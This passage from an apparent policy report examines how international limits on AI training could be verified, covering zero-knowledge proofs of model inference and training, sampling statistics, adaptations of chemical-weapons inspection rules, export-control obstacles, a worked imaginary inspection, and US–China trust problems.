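Sable is not zero-knowledge, however. Each proof reveals small, random pieces of an encoded copy of the weights. The encoding contains redundant information, so anyone who collects half of the pieces can calculate the rest. After T proofs, a collector would have an expected share of

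1 − e^(−153T/2²²)

of the pieces, which reaches one half after about 19,000 proofs. A developer that proved 1,000 replies a day would have given away its model in less than three weeks. Solberg therefore recommends Sable, as built, only for models whose weights are already public.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the integer version. The host runs its normal model and records the intermediate results. It then proves a random selection of small steps, allowing for the rounding error expected in each.

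Under the default settings, a host could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Song chose this threshold because the common ways of saving money, such as substituting a smaller model, make more than half of the steps incorrect. Lowering the threshold to 10% would make a proof require about 6.6 times as much computation. In tests on five models, the method wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million correctly computed blocks of multiplication. But a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds, and Song has not yet shown that the newest version is fully zero-knowledge.

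### Proving a random sample of replies

A host could prove only a sample of its replies. It would first record fingerprints of all of them, and the inspectors would then choose at random which ones it had to prove. Proving one request in 1,000 would add roughly 7–9% to the host's normal computing.

Suppose 1% of the replies came from a model other than the committed one. As with the false serial numbers in the chip count, requesting proofs for 300 randomly chosen replies would catch at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The number of proofs needed depends on how rare the violation is and hardly at all on how many customers the host has.

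| Share of replies from another model | Proofs for a 95% chance of catching one | Time to produce them on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 47 minutes |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 8 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 3 days |

For a large data centre these costs are trivial. Checking 300 proofs would take an ordinary computer about an hour and a half.

The calculation assumes that every reply from another model fails the check, but FlashProve's default setting doesn't guarantee that, because two good models often produce the same next token. If the substitute's output matched the committed model's 90% of the time, only a tenth of its replies would fail, and the chance of catching one with 300 proofs would drop to about 26% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰).

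Failures in honest replies can also hide substitutions. If the host served the 16-bit version and rounding caused 6.8–9.4% of its replies to fail, inspectors would see 20 to 28 failures in 300 proofs. They could hardly pick out the three they would expect from a 1% substitution. FlashProve is therefore usable for spot checks only if the host really serves the integer version, and the inspectors would do better with the setting that checks every token.

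### Safety, origin and other chips

A valid proof ties a reply to a particular set of weights, but those weights could belong to a dangerous model, so inspectors would need a list of approved commitments, drawn up after the models had been tested. Solberg warns that the checker must never rely on the provider alone for the commitment, because the provider could commit to a different model.

A proof also does not show where or when the computation took place. Song describes it as evidence that the provider possesses a valid record of the computation, regardless of which chips produced it. A host could answer its customers' queries and compute valid proofs at an undeclared site, leaving its declared chips free to train a new model.

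Lui pairs zero-knowledge proofs with separate measures to account for undeclared computation, such as the sensors and memory checks that researchers are developing. Without these measures, a host under a training ban could provide a valid proof for every reply it sent and still train a model in secret.

### Proofs of training

A proof of training would show that the host started from random weights, applied the declared code to the declared data for a certain number of steps, and ended with the committed model. It could confirm that the run stayed below a cap without revealing the weights, the code or the data. Nobody has produced such a proof for a large language model.

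Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) used Kaizen, the best-known early system, to prove the training of an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. Each training step used 16 images and took about 15 minutes to prove. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, for a network one forty-thousandth the size of Maverick. But the finished proof was only 1.6 MB and took about an eighth of a second to check, regardless of how many steps it covered.

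Even at FlashProve's lower overhead, proving a whole large training run would be impractical. In the earlier example, a developer trained a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days. At 72 times the original computation, proving that run would take the same chips nearly 18 years.

Random selection would help here too. If the host divided the run into 100,000 stretches and proved 30 chosen at random, the proofs would take about 2% as much computation as the run. They would have a 96% chance of exposing a host that had faked a tenth of the stretches, the same as rerunning those 30 on a trusted cluster. But this assumes that proving training takes no more computation, relative to the original work, than proving replies. The rounding problem would also be worse, because small differences build up from one training step to the next, and few developers would agree to avoid it by training their best models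 in integer arithmetic.

Some researchers are trying to prove narrower claims. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to an authorised set of training data without proving each training step. This might help a hospital show that a model had learned only from approved records, but it would not reveal how much computing power the developer had used. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are discussing proofs of the amount of computation used in training. The same account describes proving which model is running as feasible with current methods, but lists evidence about training as a direction for future research.

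A complete proof of training would still cover only the run that the host chose to prove. If the developer had distilled the declared model from a larger, undeclared one, the proof would leave out the operations used to train the larger model.

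## How would the chemical rules have to change for AI?

Most of the principles behind the chemical rules would still make sense at an AI site, but some of the procedures would expose the secrets they are meant to protect, and one would switch off the equipment inspectors came to check. Negotiators would probably borrow from other treaties too. A comparison of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, published by Sweden's Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), concluded that a multilateral AI treaty would probably need a hybrid of existing inspection regimes.

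### Rules that carry over

The OPCW may require only the information it needs. An AI agreement could apply this rule more strictly. Chemical inspectors decide during the visit which records to read, but if a sealed machine does the checking, negotiators can list in advance every check it may run and every result it may report.

The list should also limit the number of answers. If each answer reveals at most two bits and inspectors may ask 200 questions per visit, a dishonest inspector could extract up to 400 bits each time. Six visits would be enough to leak a 300-byte training method (2,400 bits) if the questions could reach the right file, so a yearly limit would protect the host better than a limit per visit. Inspectors would need a quick way to add questions as AI methods changed, but firms would want time to study each new question before a machine ran it on their files.

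On-site storage would also carry over. It is optional for a chemical plant's photographs and plans, but at an AI site it would have to be compulsory for weights, training code, data and detailed logs. Only fingerprints and agreed answers would leave the site. The agreement should also set a date for deleting the stored records, since they would include customers' conversations.

The fullest draft of an AI treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), takes a similar approach to code and data. A new technical body would review them at the training site or through a secure channel it had approved. The host would supervise this access, which would be logged. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from the site.

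### Rules that need rewriting

The OPCW's secrecy agreement lasts for five years after an inspector leaves the organization. That is long enough for most AI secrets, because rivals would probably discover or surpass a training method well before then. For AI, a more serious problem is whom the inspectors would sign with. OPCW inspectors sign with the Technical Secretariat, which employs them and does not compete with the plants they visit. Scher and colleagues' draft requires inspectors representing the United States and China to be present at the site and approve each monitored training run in writing. If those inspectors signed secrecy agreements only with their own governments, each would owe secrecy only to the government most interested in learning the secret.

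Inspectors would have to owe their duty of confidentiality to the host state or to an international body, and both governments would have to promise not to question them about anything beyond compliance. The agreement should also bar inspectors from developing AI models for a period after they leave, and from inspecting competing firms in quick succession.

Sampling would need a different procedure, because a sample of data is a perfect copy. A chemist can test a few millilitres of liquid without acquiring the plant's stock, and the test uses up some of the sample. If inspectors took away a different 1% of a model's weights on each visit, they would have the whole model after 100 visits. An AI agreement would therefore exclude off-site laboratories. Inspectors would still choose samples at random, but each sample would be a stretch of recorded computation, which a sealed machine would rerun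 at the site.

The host's right to withhold information would have to become stronger, and using it would have to carry greater consequences for the host. The OPCW Annex lets a state take "such measures as they deem necessary to protect confidentiality", provided that it still demonstrates compliance. A chemical plant can often do that with its secrets covered, because inspectors can still follow pipes or look for drums of a banned chemical. A rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' requests, so a host could let inspectors into every room and still not demonstrate compliance.

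An AI agreement could let the host refuse outright to show people its weights, code or customer data. In exchange, the host would have to let a machine check them, and it would comply only if the check succeeded, no matter how hard it had tried. The IAEA's managed access rule is already closer to this standard than the chemical rule is.

### Rules that fail

The Convention lets a host log off computers and turn off data displays during a challenge inspection. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still examine the reactors, but at a data centre they need to examine the computers themselves, and chips lose the contents of their working memory when the power goes off. A host could use this right to erase the evidence of a forbidden training run.

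The agreement could still let staff log off office computers and cover screens, but the racks would have to keep doing their normal work or save its exact state before stopping. Scher and colleagues' draft uses switching off as a penalty for failed verification: if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about a group of chips, the host must power them off, and inspectors then check that they stay off. Powering off the chips prevents further violations but doesn't show inspectors what the chips did earlier.

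Routinely circulating declarations would also fail, because an AI declaration would reveal far more than the redacted ones the OPCW circulates. Scher and colleagues' draft requires a register of every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, with its location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update it at least every 90 days. If all members received the register, a saboteur or thief could obtain a map of the world's AI data centres from a source in just one member government.

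Members who never saw the evidence would have to trust the inspectors, as readers of METR's redacted report had to trust METR. As a compromise, the inspectorate could send every member the result of each check and a list of the host's refusals, but keep the register to itself. A state that doubted a result could ask for a second check by different inspectors, but would not receive the underlying data.

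### Confidentiality in the existing proposals

Under Article X of Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body must take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. Inspectors on a challenge inspection must take "absolute care" with sensitive information and pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. The same article also requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered.

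This matters because Article IV requires a host to give the technical body, on request, copies of the weights of any model it trains with more than 10²² operations. New training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, so most of these models would be small by current standards. But the draft also counts further training of existing models as a training run, and permits it up to 10²³ operations. An American developer that updated its best model with more than 10²² operations could therefore have to hand over the updated weights. Read literally, Article X would then require the technical body to pass those weights to China.

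Scher and colleagues probably did not intend this. Article IV also requires protection against copying and unauthorised disclosure, and the draft leaves many details to later annexes. They list leaks of sensitive information and the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their plan, but accept them because they consider a race to superintelligence much more dangerous. A government that did not share that view would want the two articles rewritten before it signed.

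Article X has other gaps. It makes revealing a whistleblower's identity a violation of the agreement but has no equivalent rule for revealing a trade secret. It does not provide for classifying information or compensating a firm after a leak. It also cancels any non-disclosure contract that would stop an employee from reporting a violation, and the employee may report directly to a foreign government. This helps catch cheats, but the article does not limit how much secret material a whistleblower may include in a report.

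Under the draft, a challenge inspection needs the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, which no state can do alone under the chemical treaty. This veto would keep secrets safe, but it would also remove most of the deterrent value of challenge inspections between the two countries that matter most. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country.

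Article VII allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at especially sensitive data centres, such as those of armed forces. This is a sensible principle for commercial sites too, once the automated checks work.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes starting with national regulation, then building an international agency to monitor it. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive detailed but anonymised reports on how the chips were used. They could also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but nothing about what it was computing.

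The puzzle protects secrets well. But a chip might also be slow because it was serving customers, so inspectors would need another way to find out what it was doing. Belfield accepts that safety tests would require much deeper access, perhaps including access to the weights.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) instead proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies rather than wait for futuristic verification technology. But because auditors would read the evidence directly, protecting trade secrets and model weights would depend almost entirely on secrecy agreements and penalties, which are weak between rival states.

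In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also expect that outsiders could verify and audit limits on AI development. The rules for any such audit have to specify who may read the auditors' evidence and what happens to anyone who leaks it.

### Showing technology to an inspector can be an export

An inspection could be lawful under a treaty and still break the host's export laws. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person as an export, even if both people are in California. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Scher and colleagues mention the concept as a way for governments to stop restricted research from spreading. The same rules could stop an American engineer from answering a Chinese inspector's questions.

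The rules on model weights have recently loosened. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export classification for certain weights. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The rescission removed the classification for weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

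Weights could still become subject to control at short notice, because the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June 2026 that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreign users, so it disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted those employees and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5.

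The June letter matters to inspectors because it treated using a model over the internet as an export. In three earlier opinions, the Bureau of Industry and Security had said that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no source code or technology. A foreign inspector could probably send test questions to a model without a licence under those opinions, but might need one under the letter's reasoning. A customer of Anthropic sued to overturn the letter, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its powers.

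The Trump administration had not published a separate framework for releasing advanced models by mid-October, which adds to the uncertainty. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Sealed machines would reduce the legal problem. American law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something. Training code might well meet that definition, but the answer "below the cap" would not help anyone build a model. The machine itself could still need an export licence, because the United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to organisations headquartered in China.

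The simplest solution would be a standing exemption from export controls for accredited inspectors, limited to the information that the agreement allows them to see. American export rules already contain a licence exception for items that the OPCW and the IAEA use in official inspections. China proposed AI export controls in October 2026, so Chinese law would need a matching exemption. Otherwise, a Chinese firm could tell American inspectors that Chinese law forbade it to answer.

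### An imaginary inspection

The following illustrative inspection combines rules from the Chemical Weapons Convention and Scher and colleagues' draft with machines that engineers have so far only partly built.

An American firm runs a data centre with 10,000 chips, under an agreement that caps each training run at 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Its first run used 3.1 × 10²⁵. It then trained for another 60 days, using

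10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The firm says the second run produced a separate model. China suspects it continued the first, which would bring the total to 5.2 × 10²⁵ and break the cap. The inspectors therefore need to know whether the second run started from random weights.

The two governments have already approved a list of inspectors from other countries, exempted them from export controls, and signed a facility agreement for the site. A sealed room with 100 AI chips is ready, and the firm has saved copies of its weights throughout both runs. The Council does not vote to stop the request, and the firm has 24 hours before it must let the inspectors in.

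| Stage | Who enters | What the host covers | What a machine checks | What leaves the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, 24 hours | Nobody from outside | Papers, whiteboards and office screens | Network taps keep recording fingerprints | People and vehicles, after a search for storage devices |
| Tour and chip count, day 1 | Five inspectors, with government escorts | Job names, network diagrams and control screens | Nothing; inspectors read 300 serial numbers | The number that match the register |
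| Reruns, days 2 and 3 | Nobody enters the sealed room | All weights, code and data | The starting weights and 30 random stretches of training | 31 answers |
| Departure, day 4 | Inspectors and escorts meet in an office | Everything not on the agreed list | Nothing | Signed findings and a list of refusals |

During the notice period, the firm may tidy its offices but may not shut down the server racks or delete records. Officials need to search people as well as vehicles at the exits, because a memory card is small enough to hide on a person. OPCW inspectors may not search people, but Scher and colleagues' draft allows it. The inspectors leave their own phones and watches outside.

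On the tour, the firm refuses to open a locked room, which it says contains another customer's equipment. The inspectors ask to measure the electricity going into it instead. The room draws 3 kilowatts, which could run at most four H100s at full power (about 0.7 kilowatts each). The inspectors record the refusal and move on. If the firm had refused the measurement too, they would have reported that they could not account for the room.

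To test the firm's account of the second run, the inspectors choose 30 of the run's 100,000 stretches at random to be rerun. The sealed room also checks that the starting weights came from an agreed random procedure. If the firm had really started from its first model, it would have had to invent the early part of the run. If that part made up a tenth of the run, the reruns would have a 96% chance of exposing it, as in the earlier examples. Each stretch takes six chip-days to rerun, so 100 chips finish all 30 in a little under two days, within the 84 hours that the Convention allows for a challenge inspection.

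The starting weights and 29 of the stretches pass, but one stretch does not match. The inspectors ask to read the code for that stretch, and the firm refuses because the code contains an unpublished training method. Under the facility agreement, the firm has 12 hours to propose another check. It offers to repeat the stretch and ten neighbouring stretches on chips from a different supplier. All 11 match, and the inspectors record the original mismatch as a probable hardware fault.

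If the firm had offered nothing, or the new reruns had failed, the inspectors would have counted the two runs as one. The total would have exceeded the cap, and the report would have stated that the firm had not shown compliance. That finding is weaker than a proven violation, but under a rule like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, the firm would have to switch off the chips until it could satisfy the inspectors. A refusal would therefore seriously harm an honest firm, and a hostile state might demand secret code just to provoke one. To prevent this, the agreement could allow the penalty only after a machine check had failed and the host had declined every reasonable alternative.

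Before the inspectors leave, the firm reads their findings and may object to anything irrelevant to the cap. It can't remove the failed rerun or its own two refusals. The report to all members states that the chip count matched the register, that the second run was separate, and that both runs were below the cap. It omits how efficiently the firm uses its chips and how many operations the second run took. China also receives the 31 original answers and the results of the extra reruns, but no code, data or weights. The saved copies stay locked up at the site for a year in case China asks for another check, and then the firm may delete them.

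## Could firms trust foreign inspectors?

States rarely agree to forgo certain weapons, even though doing so could save them vast sums. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. A state needs access to a rival's sites to check that the rival is keeping its promise, but that access may also show it how to attack or out-arm the rival. The rival therefore refuses access, and the two states reach no agreement, even though both would have gained from one.

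### How much openness an agreement needs

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could secretly arm while another watches it. The first state keeps its promise if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here τ is the chance of detecting an attempt to arm, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one period. S is the largest reward the other side could offer for compliance, which a cheater would lose. G is the value of new weapons to the cheater, compared with being punished. The attempt costs k, and δ, which is slightly below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

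Suppose S is 10, G is 40, k is 1, and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. If an attempt to cheat has a 10% chance of success, inspectors need to detect at least 22% of attempts. If the state could cheat faster, and its chance of success doubled to 20%, they would need to detect 62.5%.

Inspectors could also learn so much that their government would do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. If the host in this example were safe only when inspections detected no more than 50% of attempts, an agreement would be possible at the slower rate of arming but not at the faster one.

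Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to check on Germany, but Britain resisted them because they might reveal its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could monitor from outside, and accepted inspections only when they thought the security risk was mild.

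### Where AI falls

The trade-off gets worse when inspectors have to look more closely and when the host keeps other secrets in the same place. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, because a warship is large and looks different from civilian ships. Data centres are large too, so a limit on the number of big ones has fairly good prospects. A limit on training or research has worse prospects, because the evidence is in the code and logs, which also contain the firm's most valuable methods.

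*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control is hardest when inspectors can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the technology is deeply embedded in the wider economy. Advanced AI meets both conditions.

Rapid progress makes this harder. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, a state that broke a training limit would gain an advantage sooner, and inspectors would need to see more to deter violations.

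In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the theory to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Better analysis software would help inspectors detect undeclared runs, but it would also help them deduce secrets from the same records. If the host responded by releasing less information, opponents of the agreement could point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more access. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. The two countries could not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

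*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more optimistic, concluding that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying limits on AI would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. That preparation includes affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a basic inspection system that governments could expand quickly in a crisis.

Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out two things that matter for AI firms. In the model, monitoring never produces a false accusation, but an honest rerun of AI training can fail to match the original because of rounding or faulty hardware. The model also treats each state as a single actor, but under an AI agreement the government would decide whether to accept the inspectors while the firm would bear most of the commercial risk.

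### Why chemical companies accepted inspections

Two American industries have faced this choice and reacted differently. The Chemical Manufacturers Association advised US negotiators on the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade, then lobbied the Senate to approve it. The Senate did so in April 1997, by 74 votes to 26.

The companies had a commercial reason to support the treaty. It restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the association estimated that American firms could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. That was only about 1% of the industry's exports, but the companies also needed to repair their reputation after protests over Agent Orange in Vietnam, the deadly gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 and the discovery that Western suppliers had helped Iraq make chemical weapons.

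Drug companies had less to gain. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but does not provide for routine inspections. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits. The American drug companies' association, PhRMA, supported the ban but opposed routine visits to its members' plants. It would accept inspections only after a specific accusation, and it wanted the inspected company to have the final say on what was confidential.

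Drug companies were used to regular inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration, whose staff can go to prison for revealing trade secrets. Foreign inspectors would have been harder to prosecute, and their visits could have led patients to suspect that a medicine factory was making weapons. Russian inspectors had already visited two of Pfizer's American sites in 1994, under an agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States. One of the sites, in Indiana, had been a biological weapons plant during the Second World War.

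The table compares the two industries with AI developers. The last column is an inference from the evidence on AI secrets.

| | Chemical companies | Drug companies | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical secrets | Catalysts and process conditions | Production microbes and unreleased drugs | Weights, code and training methods |
| What a thief could do with a sample | Analyse it | Grow more of it | Copy it exactly, if it is a complete file |
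| Effect on reputation | Could distance the industry from chemical weapons | Could link medicines with germ weapons | Could show that a firm keeps its safety promises |
| Penalty for staying outside | Lost exports | No comparable loss | Whatever the agreement imposes |

AI developers' secrets are more like the drug industry's than the chemical industry's. Many medicines come from microbes that a firm has spent years improving, and a few living cells on a swab could be enough to start a new culture. Researchers at Tufts University put the average cost of developing a drug at about $800 million in 2001, including the cost of failed drugs. An AI agreement might therefore need a trade penalty or some other strong incentive before developers would support it the way chemical companies supported their own agreement.

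### Why the biological protocol collapsed

On 25 July 2001, the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. He said it would not improve other countries' compliance and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". Without American support, the negotiations collapsed.

The drug industry was only partly responsible. The Bush administration was sceptical of multilateral treaties in general and had abandoned the Kyoto Protocol on climate change a few months earlier. It also had biological secrets of its own. That September, The New York Times revealed American biodefence projects, including one in which the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Britain and Germany had large drug industries too, but their governments wanted to keep negotiating.

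The industry probably had more influence on the draft's contents. American negotiators had resisted random visits for years, partly because of PhRMA's objections, and the final text gave hosts considerable control over access. Washington then rejected the draft partly because it was too weak to catch cheats. AI companies could cause a similar failure without opposing an agreement outright if they won so many exemptions that governments no longer believed the inspections would work.

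### Reasons for distrust

A firm can't know whom an inspector will report to after the visit. Intelligence services exploited the UN's inspections in Iraq, and an inspector at an AI firm might come from the government that most wants the firm's methods. Chemical inspections have led to no known trade-secret leaks, but that is weak evidence of how inspectors would behave under pressure from such a government.

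One leak could also be irreversible. A developer can't recall weights that someone has posted online, or take back a training method that a rival has learned. Compensation would not restore the lead either. Under the American law on chemical inspections, a firm has to wait a year before it can sue the government, and Amodei estimates that the lead over Chinese models could be gone by then.

These objections are strongest when inspectors can read the firm's files, and much weaker when they count chips or see only the output of a sealed machine.

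### What states can already steal

The boldest reply is that firms have little secrecy left to lose. In AI Frontiers, Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also question staff and use AI systems to search company data for violations.

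Choussat and Khoja accept that foreign inspections would make companies transparent to a competing nation. But they argue that a determined state could already get the same information by hacking, bribing employees or tampering with hardware. Employees also move between companies and take ideas with them. A country that raced ahead would therefore soon lose its secrets anyway.

The argument is plausible at today's level of security, but AI companies would be unlikely to welcome an agreement that worked only while their security was weak. Theft is also slower and less certain than inspection, because a spy has to find the right file without getting caught, while an inspector with read-only access could search the whole archive on the first day.

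Choussat and Khoja point out that Russian and American inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Under New START, however, the warheads stayed covered during the count, while inspectors with access to a whole AI lab would see the equivalent of a warhead's design.

Mutual exposure might still discourage abuse, because each country could respond to a leak by expelling the other's inspectors, but this depends on both countries wanting the agreement to last. Daley doubts that the leading country would want even an agreement to declare training runs if it expected its lead to become permanent. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China, for its part, will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a deal. The threat would give China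 a reason to join, much as the loss of exports gave American chemical companies one, but it would not reassure Chinese firms about the inspectors.

### Neutral inspectors and guarded gates

A state could refuse inspectors it distrusts, as it can under the chemical and nuclear treaties. It could also insist on inspectors from countries with no leading AI companies. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, recommends Australia for this role. A country with its own advanced AI companies might go easy on them or use inspections to spy on their rivals, whereas Australia's models are far behind the frontier. The article admits that Beijing is unlikely to consider an American ally fully neutral, and suggests that Australia contribute to a multilateral body instead.

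Inspectors from neutral countries could still have ties to the leading developers, because many of the people who can understand a large training run have worked for one or hope to. An Australian inspector could also sell a method as easily as an American inspector could, though the Australian government would have less reason to ask for it. Using neutral inspectors would therefore reduce the risk of state espionage more than the risk of bribery.

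Equipment could replace many of the inspectors. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) writes that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes such a system for rival states, but the paper is still a working draft.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles, also kept inspectors mostly outside the factories they monitored. To check that production had stopped, Soviet and later Russian inspectors, up to 30 at a time, spent 13 years outside a private company's plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for American missiles. American inspectors did the same at a Soviet factory in Votkinsk. The inspectors checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but had no general right to tour the factory.

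The Magna plant is probably the best American precedent for a long-term foreign presence at a company with military secrets. The arrangement worked because a missile is too big to leave the plant unnoticed. At a data centre, a forbidden model could be useful to its owner without leaving the building, so inspectors at the gate would also need network taps or other evidence of what the chips were doing.

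### Hosts that plead secrecy

Inspectors have reasons to distrust hosts too. In early 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect two North Korean sites that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme. In March, it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Iran secretly tested centrifuges at Kalaye Electric, a Tehran workshop disguised as a watch factory. In 2003 it delayed full access and environmental sampling for months while it renovated the building. Inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium when they took samples that August. An AI inspectorate might find nothing after a similar delay, because the host could use those months to overwrite every trace of a forbidden training run.

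A host can also misuse its right to refuse inspectors. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors. The agency said it had lost about a third of its core group of experts on Iran.

But refusing inspection does not always mean guilt. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. Because inspectors never had enough access to reassure other countries, American intelligence agencies kept presuming that the programmes existed, and the United States invaded in 2003.

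A simple calculation shows how hard it is to interpret a refusal. Suppose 5% of hosts are cheating and 90% of the cheats refuse to show inspectors their code. If 30% of honest firms also refuse, to protect their methods, cheats account for only about 14% of refusals:

0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.14.

Suppose firms can instead let a sealed machine check the code. If only 2% of honest firms refuse, and cheats refuse as often as before, about 70% of refusals come from cheats. A safer way to prove compliance therefore protects honest firms and makes a refusal stronger evidence of cheating.

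Even then, the host's government might claim that military secrecy ruled out any check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also points out that one hidden training run proves a violation, but no number of checks that find nothing can prove that no hidden runs exist. A suspicious state can therefore always ask for another inspection, which a cheating host can always call spying.

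### What American companies have said

American AI companies have shown more support for slowing AI development than for admitting foreign inspectors. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers appealed in July 2026 for tools to pace AI development. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the same message.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to start with independent evaluators inside companies, then coordinate among democracies, and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". According to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the plan. Karpf questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

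Anthropic says its evaluators need to be independent and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. A Chinese government inspector could meet the rule on shares but would have a more serious conflict of interest. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that Anthropic bars access to its models from China and from majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The company would have to make a large exception to these policies to let a Chinese inspector read its training code.

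No leading American developer is known to have offered to admit Chinese inspectors. Companies might be more willing to accept inspectors who never saw code or weights, but their public statements do not make clear whether they would.

### What Chinese officials and researchers have said

Amodei's September essay also asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips to China. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ...", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

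The state-run *Global Times* quoted three Chinese researchers who shared this suspicion. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". If Beijing agrees, it may treat American inspectors in a Chinese AI laboratory much as it would at a military base.

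A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai has also examined the commercial interests behind Anthropic's policy proposals, and sees a gap between American companies' safety claims and their actual interests. These criticisms are mainly about American motives and don't rule out inspections, but they suggest that Chinese firms would distrust a system designed in San Francisco as much as American firms would distrust inspectors from Beijing.

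Some Chinese specialists are working on the problem with foreign colleagues. Shih and colleagues, who include the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong and the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding, call for research on verification tools that China and the United States can both trust. They also call for discussions with public authorities and industry about which arrangements would be acceptable.

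### Smaller steps

The US and Chinese governments have so far chosen measures that do not involve inspectors. In September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) favours "AI safety in parallel", a modest approach in which each country works on the risks at home. IFP would go further and use the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

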